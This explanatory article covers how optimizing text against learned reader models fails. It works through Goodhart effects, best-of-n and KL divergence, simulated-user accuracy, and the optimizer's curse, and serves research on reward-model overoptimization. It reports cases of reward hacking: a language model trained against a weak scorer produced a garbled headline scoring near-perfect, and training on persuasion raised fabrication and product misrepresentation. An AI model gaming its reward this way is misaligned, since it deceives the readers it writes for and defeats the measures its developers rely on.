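# How optimizing text against a learned model of its readers fails: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects

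## Reader models and what it means to optimize text against one

A reader model is a learned function that takes a text, sometimes together with facts about the reader, and predicts how readers will respond to it. Publishers, advertisers and developers of AI systems use such models to compare texts before anyone has read them. For example, a news site might have a language model write a hundred candidate headlines for each article. A click predictor, trained on records of which past headlines readers clicked, scores them, and the site publishes the highest-scoring one. This is much easier than testing a hundred headlines on live visitors. But the site now selects headlines by their predicted clicks, and a predictor that works well on ordinary headlines can fail on the ones it scores highest.

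The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. A shorter version is now better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Prediction, response and interest

The news site example involves three quantities. The predicted response, U, is the score the reader model gives a text, which the site optimizes. The actual response, V, is what real readers do, believe or feel after reading the text. Here, it is the share of people shown the headline who click. The reader's interest, W, is what is good for the reader, such as whether the article was worth the time and left the reader correctly informed.

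U and V can differ even on a choice between two headlines. The American site Upworthy tested headlines on randomly divided visitors between 2013 and 2015, and the results are public. In one test, a headline about a woman who says a superhero has a mental illness drew clicks from 1.20% of the people who saw it. A rival for the same article, which named Batman and ended with a question, drew 0.27%. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, asked two language models to pick the winner, and both picked the loser, while a model trained on click records picked correctly. (Jung and An chose this pair because it came out that way, so it illustrates the gap and says nothing about how common it is.)

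V and W diverge for a different reason. Readers may dislike clickbait and still click it, as Jung and An point out, so a click predictor can be right about every click on headlines that readers dislike. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) links clickbait to frustrated readers and a slow loss of trust in the outlet.

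One experiment has data on both gaps. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a language model to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Real people then compared its pitches with those of the untrained model and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the actual response had risen along with the predicted one. An automated check found that the share of pitches misrepresenting the product also rose, from 2.28% to 2.60%. Across 1,024 products, that is about three more pitches, which alone is weak evidence of harm. The results for social media posts were larger but less consistent, with disinformation rising from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts for one model and falling from 7.78% to 5.53% for another. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives clearer evidence of harm. It reports that training on persuasive effect alone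 substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, whether or not it was honest.

The four Goodhart mechanisms mainly concern the gap between U and V. A flawless reader model would close that gap but leave the one between V and W unchanged. To narrow that second gap, a site has to change what it optimizes. Aperstein and colleagues try this with a separate scorer that penalizes clickbait style during headline generation, but the scorer is itself a learned model, trained on synthetic clickbait, so it can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes the same distinction. It studies how a learned score departs from human preferences and does not address whether those preferences capture what people care about.

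### Kinds of reader model

Reader models differ in what they learn from and in which response they predict.

- Click and engagement predictors learn from logs of what readers did. Publishers and advertisers rank texts with them, and they can also supply the reward for training a generator. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes earlier advertising research that used predicted click rates in this way, though its own method aims at the click rate measured in live tests.
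- Language models prompted to play readers need no click data of their own. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) compares a panel of ten invented personas with a single generic reader as ways to rank headlines before a live test.
- Language models fine-tuned on behaviour start from general text and then train on records of human choices. Centaur and Chiron, which learned from many psychology and social-science experiments, predict how participants will act; Jung and An's model predicts clicks, far more accurately than the same model does when merely prompted.
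- Models of comprehension simulate a reader with limited attention, memory and time. Bai, Zhao and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Simulation-based Optimization for Augmented Reading*, propose using them to choose layout, length and emphasis.
- Models of brain response predict recorded brain activity from the words a person reads or hears, and neuroscientists use them to study how the brain processes language.

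The categories overlap, since a language model fine-tuned on clicks is also a click predictor. Each kind of model can turn a text into a number, and a program can revise the text to raise that number.

### Three ways to push the score up

The news site in the example uses best-of-n, the simplest method. It draws n texts from the base distribution, which is the language model's output distribution before any optimization against the reader model. It then scores each text with the reader model and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, and the computation required grows in proportion to n.

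Fine-tuning a language model on winning texts makes a single draw from it resemble a winner. In El and Zou's sales experiment, the model wrote two pitches for each product, with some reasoning before each. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, each chose one. The majority's choice became a training example, along with the reasoning written before it, and the other pitch was discarded. (The version that real people later judged was also trained to predict the simulated customers' comments.) Further rounds compound the selection. If each round reproduced the distribution of winners exactly, ten rounds of best-of-2 would equal one round of best-of-1,024.

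Reinforcement learning does away with the fixed batch of candidates. The language model writes a text, the reader model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring texts become more likely; the cycle then repeats many times. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a commercial case at Meta. They first collected past ads in which the advertiser had varied the text and kept the image, title and targeting the same. From pairs of these they trained a reward model to give the text with the higher click rate the higher score. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, to maximize

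average of [ U(text) − β · KL − α · length ]

where β and α are fixed weights. The length term was there because the model otherwise drifted towards ads that were too long. The KL term holds the model near its starting point.

In a ten-week randomized test on about 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose tool only imitated good ads (p = 0.03). This gain in V was measured on real users, so optimizing against a reader model can work, at least at the strength Meta chose. But clicks are still a proxy. Jiang and colleagues note that advertisers ultimately want purchases, which are too rare to give a steady training signal.

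The same method can go badly wrong with a weaker scorer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a scorer of sensational style that agreed with human labels on 65% of test headlines. Reinforcement learning against this scorer produced one headline, about wearable devices, that ended with "this message message pity introduction" and scored 0.99996 out of 1.

### How far optimization moves the text

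To compare these methods, researchers need a common measure of optimization strength. One is simply n, another is the score reached. The most widely used is KL divergence, which rests on the density ratio: how many times more likely a text is after optimization than before it. If the base distribution p yields a certain headline once in a thousand draws and the optimized distribution q yields it once in ten, its density ratio is 100. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the texts that the optimized writer produces:

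KL = average over texts from q of ln( q(text) / p(text) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A site that redraws until it gets a headline from the top 1% of predicted responses multiplies the probability of each such headline by 100, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n is slightly gentler, since its winner need not come from the top 1/n of the base distribution. Let r be the fraction of base texts that score no higher than a given text. For that text to win, the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower, which happens with probability rⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could have been the winner. The density ratio is therefore n · rⁿ⁻¹, the expression derived in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

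KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL (nats) | Highest density ratio | Chance that the winner is in the base distribution's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,000 | practically 100% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true KL when each text is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n. If the base distribution contained only two equally likely headlines, KL could never exceed ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n became. A site whose language model keeps proposing the same few headlines is therefore optimizing less than the formula gives for its n.

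KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n is a poor method for strong optimization. OpenAI researchers, working with GPT-3-generation models on tasks such as summarization, typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same KL.

The methods also differ in how much they can raise the probability of a rare text. Best-of-n makes a text at most n times as likely as it was. If the language model writes a garbled text once in a million draws, best-of-100 will return it at most once in ten thousand runs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such fixed cap. Beirami and colleagues give its ideal solution, in which the density ratio is proportional to e^(U/β). With β at 0.1, if one text scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other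 rises by a factor of about 22,000, however rare it was originally.

A modest KL does not rule this out, because KL is an average. Suppose an optimized writer produces the same garbled headline 1% of the time, and the base distribution produces it once in a billion draws. The density ratio at that headline is ten million, but the shift adds only about 0.15 nats to the KL.

### The four Goodhart effects

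Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a 2017 post that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms. David Manheim then helped turn the post into a paper, as Garrabrant explained in MIRI's *New paper* (2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. On the news site, the proxy is U and the goal is V.

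Regressional Goodhart occurs because every prediction contains some error. The highest-scoring headline out of a hundred probably owes part of its score to a lucky error, so its click rate will tend to fall short of the prediction. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization produces headlines unlike any in the click records, where the relation the predictor learned from ordinary headlines no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when the predictor relies on a feature that accompanies clicks but doesn't cause them. If the site's editors used to reserve the word "exclusive" for big stories, the word will predict clicks, but adding it to a routine story will not make the story big. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as a contributor who learns which headlines the predictor scores highly and submits ones that also serve the contributor, or who buys fake clicks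 to distort the records the predictor learns from.

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effects often occur together. The garbled headline from Xu and colleagues was far from ordinary headlines, and its score was also an error that optimization had selected for. Distinguishing the effects is still useful because their remedies differ. More accurate predictions reduce the regressional effect, for example, but do little against someone buying clicks.

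To give stronger assurance than testing can, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks one against the other. For a system that writes to influence people, the world model would have to include a model of its readers, so the guarantee would be vulnerable to the same four Goodhart effects.

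## How well present reader models predict real readers

All four Goodhart effects act on errors that a reader model makes before anyone optimizes against it. The size of these errors depends heavily on what the model learned from. Models trained on records of what readers did can predict well, at least for headlines. Language models prompted to play readers do worse, and they often err in the same direction, by simulating readers who are too patient and too well informed.

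### Picking the headline that readers click

Upworthy's headline tests give the cleanest measurement, and Jung and An built a benchmark from them. They compared only headlines that appeared on the same article with the same image and introductory text, so a difference in clicks could come only from the wording or from chance. They used tests from before October 2014 for training and later ones for evaluation. From each later test, they took the pair of headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, if the difference was statistically significant. They then counted how often each reader model picked the headline with the higher click rate in the resulting 2,892 pairs.

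| Reader model | Trained on the clicks? | Pairs correct (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | no | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | no | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier on sentence embeddings | yes | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | yes | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | yes | 86.5% |

When Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, which headline it would click, it picked the winner little more often than chance. They then fine-tuned it by showing it the headlines from one test at a time as lettered options and adjusting its weights to bring the probability of each letter closer to that headline's share of the click rates. After this training, it picked the winner in 86.5% of pairs.

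More capable models and better prompts closed only part of the gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than the simple classifier. With more reasoning and a majority vote over five answers, it matched the classifier on a sample of 600 pairs. A fine-tuned model with only 0.6 billion parameters beat every prompted model. Jung and An conclude that the training signal matters more than model size or prompting, and their results support this well for headlines.

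The question mark was the clearest example of a feature that the prompted models misjudged. In the real tests, a headline with a question mark tended to lose to a rival without one (the correlation between having the question mark and winning was −0.174). The prompted Qwen3-8B tended to favour the headline with the question mark (+0.075). It still did so when the prompt asked which headline had received the higher click rate, so the wording of the prompt did not explain the error. Opus's correlation was negative, like the real one, but less than half as strong (−0.072). A version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on clicks came close to the real figure (−0.165). An editor who optimized headlines against the prompted Qwen3-8B would therefore tend to get more questions, which readers click less.

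### Limits of the headline result

The 86.5% figure covers only pairs of headlines whose click rates differed significantly. About a third of the later tests had no such pair and dropped out of the comparison. When two headlines perform similarly, it is hard to tell which is better because clicks are rare. At a click rate of 1%, roughly the median in these data, a headline shown to 3,000 people gets about 30 clicks, and chance alone typically shifts that count by five or six.

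Accuracy also fell when the headlines in a pair performed more similarly. The fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter model was right on 87.1% of pairs in the third with the widest gaps and 79.8% in the third with the narrowest. When the best model had to pick the winner from all the headlines in a test, usually about four, it succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of those misses reflect random variation in clicks. A site that picks one headline from a hundred candidates will face many more near-ties.

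All the headlines came from one English-language publisher between 2013 and 2015, when its readers arrived mostly through social media feeds. The headlines also predate modern language models, so the benchmark does not measure how well the fine-tuned model would judge machine-written headlines, let alone headlines a machine had optimized against it.

Results for other responses were mixed. On news clicks, the fine-tuned model improved greatly when it was also given the reader's history, but a prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same history did about as well. On watch time for short videos, every method that ignored the viewer's history scored between 52% and 57%, against 50% for guessing. Even a model trained on viewing logs reached only 56.2%. The videos' available text apparently carries little information about how long people will watch.

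### Simulated users and real ones

Developers without click records often prompt a language model to play the audience, as El and Zou did when they trained a model to write sales pitches. The closest large comparison with real people comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people playing the same role in 165 benchmark tasks, in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

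Their transcripts suggest why. Simulated customers tended to supply every detail at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those from GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Simulated customers also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. Across the 31 simulators tested, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. The human data are also limited, since the participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role.

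Prompting a model to imitate people can correct obvious differences, such as message length, and still leave its messages easy to distinguish from real ones. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared simulated and real users of conversational search. The default simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users. A classifier distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it ranked a random simulated message as more machine-like than a random real one 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Prompting easily shortened the messages, but no prompt brought the AUC below about 0.85. Fine-tuning a small model on real users' messages brought it to 0.45, no better than guessing.

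This difference changed what the simulation predicted. On a difficult set of searches, real users' queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. On those same turns, the default simulated user's query found something relevant 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned one's only 14%. On an easier set, Zerhoudi and colleagues detected no bias in either. The prompted simulator was therefore most misleading where real users struggled. (The "real" messages came from the organizers of a search benchmark, who are a stand-in for ordinary customers.)

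Simulated and real participants led to opposite conclusions in a small study by Gröner and Chiou (2026), *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. Participants edited article summaries for a given audience while a system tried to learn their preferences. With GPT-4o as the participant, two learning methods quickly beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement over time. The other did, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because participants in that group mostly deleted sentences. GPT-4o's edits for children were longer than people's (157 tokens on average against 88) and more consistent, which made its preferences easier to learn. Dropouts and many exclusions reduced the human sample from 76 recruits, so the contrast is only suggestive.

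Simulated readers can also answer correctly far more often than real readers do. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested 30 science and engineering students on research findings before and after reading about them. Across both tests, the students were right 35.2% of the time and chose "I do not know" 24.1% of the time. A language model told to answer as a reader was right 91.6% of the time and never answered that it did not know. Giving it different personas barely improved the match. The large improvements came from making it answer from a short memory of the text, offering it the "I do not know" option, and drawing its answer from probabilities it had stated. The full version was right 39.1% of the time, close to the students' rate.

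Even so, Soós and colleagues found that simulated learning correlated only weakly with human learning across topics. A site that wants the most instructive article has to compare texts, and an accurate overall average is not enough for that. Jung and An cite a broader review by Graeber and Roth of over 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size.

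### Centaur and its critics

Centaur applies fine-tuning on behaviour to much more than headlines. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present it as a step towards one model of the whole mind, whereas earlier models each covered a single kind of task. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on psychological experiments described in words. The data include more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

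Critics of Centaur accept much of its predictive record. *Centaur: A model without a theory* grants that it predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, but disputes its value for theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing only outputs may not distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that does not.

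This dispute matters even to a publisher who wants only predictions, if the reader model will be used on new kinds of text. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that AlphaFold predicts protein structures usefully without modelling how proteins fold. But a reader model's match with past responses is weaker evidence about new ones if nobody knows what produced the match.

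Namazova and colleagues distinguish between predicting a person's next choice, given that person's earlier choices, and producing a whole sequence of choices alone. In one of their tests, a player chooses between two options that pay out 80% and 20% of the time, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. People notice and switch. Centaur predicted individual choices better than the Llama model it came from, although those choices were generated by a standard learning model, not by people. When Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. On a card-sorting test outside its fine-tuning data, it made many more errors than people and predicted their choices less well than a specialized model did.

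Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A later study suggested that Centaur had largely memorized patterns in the answers, as Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable and proposes using models like Centaur to generate synthetic participants. It still requires continual calibration of the models against human data they have not seen.

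### Four sources of error

The errors in these studies have at least four sources, and optimization acts on each differently.

Random error, which varies from one text to the next without a usable pattern, is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Its sources include chance in the click counts and a small training set. Jung and An's fine-tuned model was right on 77.8% of pairs when trained on a quarter of the training tests, 84.5% when trained on half, and 86.5% when trained on all of them.

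Systematic bias pushes predictions in the same direction whenever some feature is present, so it does not average out over many texts. It can change which text wins only if it varies between candidates. Simulated readers that overrate every text by the same amount still pick the same winner, but if they overrate texts with question marks, a site is likely to publish more questions the harder it optimizes.

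Missing coverage means that the training data contain few or no texts of the relevant kind. Small gaps can be harmless. When Jung and An removed every pair with a question headline from one click model's training data, its accuracy on such pairs did not measurably change. Optimization can open much larger gaps. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes two versions of the problem for models of human approval. A harmful feature may be absent from training, so the model never learns to penalize it, or a feature may be good in the small amounts seen in training and bad in large ones. If people like answers with a little persuasion in them, the model may learn that more persuasion is always better, which is the kind of error that leads to extremal Goodhart.

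Causal Goodhart starts with learned associations that aren't causal, like the one between "exclusive" and clicks at the news site. These can predict well on ordinary text, which makes them hard to notice. In logs from recommendation systems, an item's clicks depend partly on where and to whom the system showed it, so a model trained on them may partly learn the system's past choices instead of readers' tastes. Upworthy's randomized tests avoid that problem, but they randomized whole headlines, not individual words. Longer headlines won more often, but padding a short one may do nothing. The overuse of "shocking" by fine-tuned headline writers is a similar error.

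Adversarial Goodhart has no error of its own, since an adversary can exploit any of these.

These sources of error also need different remedies. Dragan argues that a model should represent uncertainty about what people want instead of settling on one best guess. A model trained only on mildly persuasive text would then make uncertain predictions about highly persuasive text. This helps with missing coverage and spurious associations, but not with systematically wrong feedback, which would make the model confident in wrong conclusions.

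### Average accuracy and behaviour as a target

A test of accuracy usually counts every text equally. Optimization counts some texts far more than others, in proportion to the density ratio. If the error is the predicted response minus the actual response, then

average error after optimization = average over base texts of ( density ratio × error )

Under best-of-n selection, the density ratio never exceeds n, so the average size of the error can grow at most n-fold. This guarantee is weak, because an average error of 0.1 points on a 100-point scale could still become 10 points when a site picks the best of 100 candidates.

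Suppose a reader model is 99.9% accurate on ordinary text, and its only errors are on the one text in a thousand that is garbled, to which it gives the highest possible score. A site that draws 10 candidates and publishes the one with the highest score will publish a garbled text about 1% of the time. This rises to about 10% with 100 candidates and 63% with 1,000. If the model instead gave garbled texts the lowest possible score, its average accuracy would be the same, but the site would almost never publish one.

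In the reversal task, a model can predict almost every choice and still miss the most important one. Namazova and colleagues include a crude model that tends to repeat the previous choice. Suppose a player picks option A for 55 rounds and then option B for 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first round, but it misses the switch, which the task is meant to measure. The rule would also never switch if it were used to generate the choices.

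A reader model with mediocre accuracy can still be a useful target. Soós and colleagues' simulated reader agreed only weakly with people on individual topics, but they used it to select articles for fine-tuning a science-writing model. Real readers of the model's articles achieved 77.7% of the possible improvement, against 71.9% with articles from the strongest rival system (p = 0.048). The raw gain in correct answers was small and not significant. The rival was also built differently, so some of the benefit may have come from fine-tuning itself and not from using the simulated reader to select articles.

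## Regressional Goodhart: choosing the best prediction also chooses its error

Ordinary prediction error is enough to cause regressional Goodhart, even if a reader model's errors average zero across all texts. How far the text with the highest prediction falls short of it depends on how large those errors are compared with the real differences between texts.

### The calculation with normal errors

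Manheim and Garrabrant model the effect as a goal plus random noise. For a reader model, this means

U = V + Z

where Z is the prediction error. Suppose V and Z are independent and normally distributed, and Z averages zero. The best forecast of V from U is then a straight line with slope Cov(U, V) / Var(U). Because Z is independent of V, Cov(U, V) equals Var(V), and Var(U) equals Var(V) + Var(Z). Among texts with the same prediction, therefore,

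average V = m + k · (U − m), where k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

and m is the average response to texts from the base distribution. The shrinkage factor k is the share of the variation in predictions that comes from real differences between texts.

If V and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, then k is 1/2, and the actual response is on average half the predicted one.

| n | Predicted response of the winner | Actual response | Actual response with a perfect reader model |
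|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Suppose that headlines have an average click rate of 1%, and that actual rates and prediction errors each have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If a site picks the headline with the highest predicted rate out of 100, the prediction will be about 2.1% and the actual rate about 1.5%. The actual rate is lower than predicted, but still much better than the 1% expected from a random headline.

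The actual response keeps rising with n, though more and more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the largest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln n). Whatever n is, selecting with the noisy model yields the same fraction of the response that selecting with a perfect model would. That fraction is the correlation between U and V, here 71%.

This holds even if errors depend on the response, as long as the two are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the shrinkage factor for that case, which is (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(Z) + 2c), where c is the covariance of V and Z. The factor is negative only if U and V are negatively correlated on ordinary texts, and nobody would use a model like that. With normal errors, then, regressional Goodhart makes the selected text worse on average than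 the model predicts, but selection doesn't lower the text's expected true value.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

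The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because the option with the highest predicted value is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) The curse is therefore especially strong when a site chooses among a hundred near-identical headlines from a language model, since most of the differences in their scores will be error.

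The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that picking the highest estimate may well be the right choice despite the curse, but that it is a mistake to believe the estimate.

### When errors have heavy tails

This reassuring conclusion depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, most may be small, but a few are enormous.

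If a text's quality V and the error Z are both normal with variance 1, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from two values of 5 than from one value of 10 and one of 0. A high-scoring text is therefore usually good as well as lucky in its error. With a heavy-tailed error, one huge error is more likely than two fairly large values, so a very high score is almost no evidence of the text's quality.

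Suppose V is still normal with variance 1, but the error exceeds any value z above 1 with probability 1/z³. (These errors average 1.5, but a constant offset does not affect which text scores highest.) Their variance is only 0.75, so this reader model looks slightly better than the one with normal errors. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.76 with the actual response, compared with 0.71 for the other model.

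| Texts kept, by predicted response | Average actual response, normal error | Average actual response, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| Top one in a million | 3.50 | 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed model is as good as the other for mild selection. Under strong selection, it is hardly better than picking texts at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both patterns in general. Both results assume that the error is independent of V. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average V of the selected texts returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

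A KL penalty does not prevent the first outcome. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed scores, an optimized writer can reach any average score while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as desired. It can do this by producing a text that scores t about c/t of the time, which adds roughly c to the average score. As t grows, such texts make up a smaller share of the output, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

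El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied when stricter selection on a measure becomes counterproductive. For a goal limited to a fixed range and an error that follows a power law, they suggest this can happen beyond roughly the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. That is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. The exact point depends on the distributions; in the example above, selection keeps helping until about the top 10%. The outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. If the goal has the heavier tail, they find that the measure predicts the goal very well at the extreme.

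### From useless selection to harmful selection

When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the actual response, selecting past the peak loses the earlier gains and returns the response to average, but not below it. The response can fall below average only if the errors depend on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. The highest scores then come mostly from very bad options, and the goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

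Majka and El-Mhamdi call an outcome benign if the goal still reaches its maximum even though its correlation with the measure fades among the top candidates. The outcome is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. In their example of the strong form, low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, and the goal surprisingly falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. To predict the damage, a developer therefore needs to know which texts get the large errors as well as the shape of the tail.

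The result for light-tailed errors can also fail if the errors depend on V. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V has a standard deviation of 1, and the reader model scores every text perfectly unless V lies between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go to texts in this range with large positive errors, so under strong selection the chosen text's actual response hardly ever exceeds 1.

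### What a heavy-tailed error looks like in a reader model

A click predictor with heavy-tailed errors might be slightly wrong on thousands of headlines but wildly overrate one that contains an odd string of words. That one error would barely change its average accuracy. A better check is how the largest error grows as the developer tests more texts. With normal errors, the largest averages about 3.2 standard deviations among a thousand texts and 4.9 among a million. With the 1/z³ errors above, it typically grows about tenfold over the same range.

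Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case on random text. A search for high-scoring sequences also found no extreme scores. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but the models were small by current standards and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails also don't explain why OpenAI researchers had found that strong optimization eventually lowers the true objective. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

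Feedback from readers is another possible source of heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually pull users' tastes towards what they have already seen. The test metric underestimated this pull. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Yet the version that scored highest on the metric (61,099) scored only 986 on the true goal, while another version scored 56,539.

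Bounding the scores is only a partial solution. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the catastrophic case in reinforcement learning, where the size of the score matters. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it selects the same text if they are all rescaled to between 0 and 1 in the same order.

### Whether this counts as Goodhart's law

Some readers of Garrabrant's original post thought this effect was too ordinary to be called a Goodhart effect. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that a team that selects players by height will not get the best player, but only because height predicts basketball ability with some irreducible error. Seven-foot players are still better on average than shorter ones, and using height as a target has not made it a worse measure.

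Much of this objection is right for normal errors. The line relating U to V stays the same however hard a site selects, so the relationship does not collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition of a Goodhart effect requires a collapse. But the measure becomes less useful for choosing among the top candidates. In the example where both variances equal 1, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all texts and about 0.30 within the top 1%. The objector accepts that correlations usually shrink in this way, but doubts that this is what Garrabrant meant.

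The heavy-tailed case is a stronger reply, because its failure would have no name without the regressional category. Selection destroys nearly all the value of the prediction in this case, even though the error is independent of the response and readers respond to each text just as they did before.

### Shrinking the predictions

The simplest remedy is to apply the formula, replacing each prediction U with m + k(U − m). A site can estimate k by publishing a random sample of headlines and taking the slope of a line fitted to actual against predicted clicks. The predictions may already be partly corrected, since training a model to minimize squared error pulls its uncertain predictions toward the average.

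Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own task instructions and keep the version with the best score. They also scored every version on 600 separate items. When the models chose among four rewrites using 16 items, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average before shrinkage, and within 0.6 points of the real average after it.

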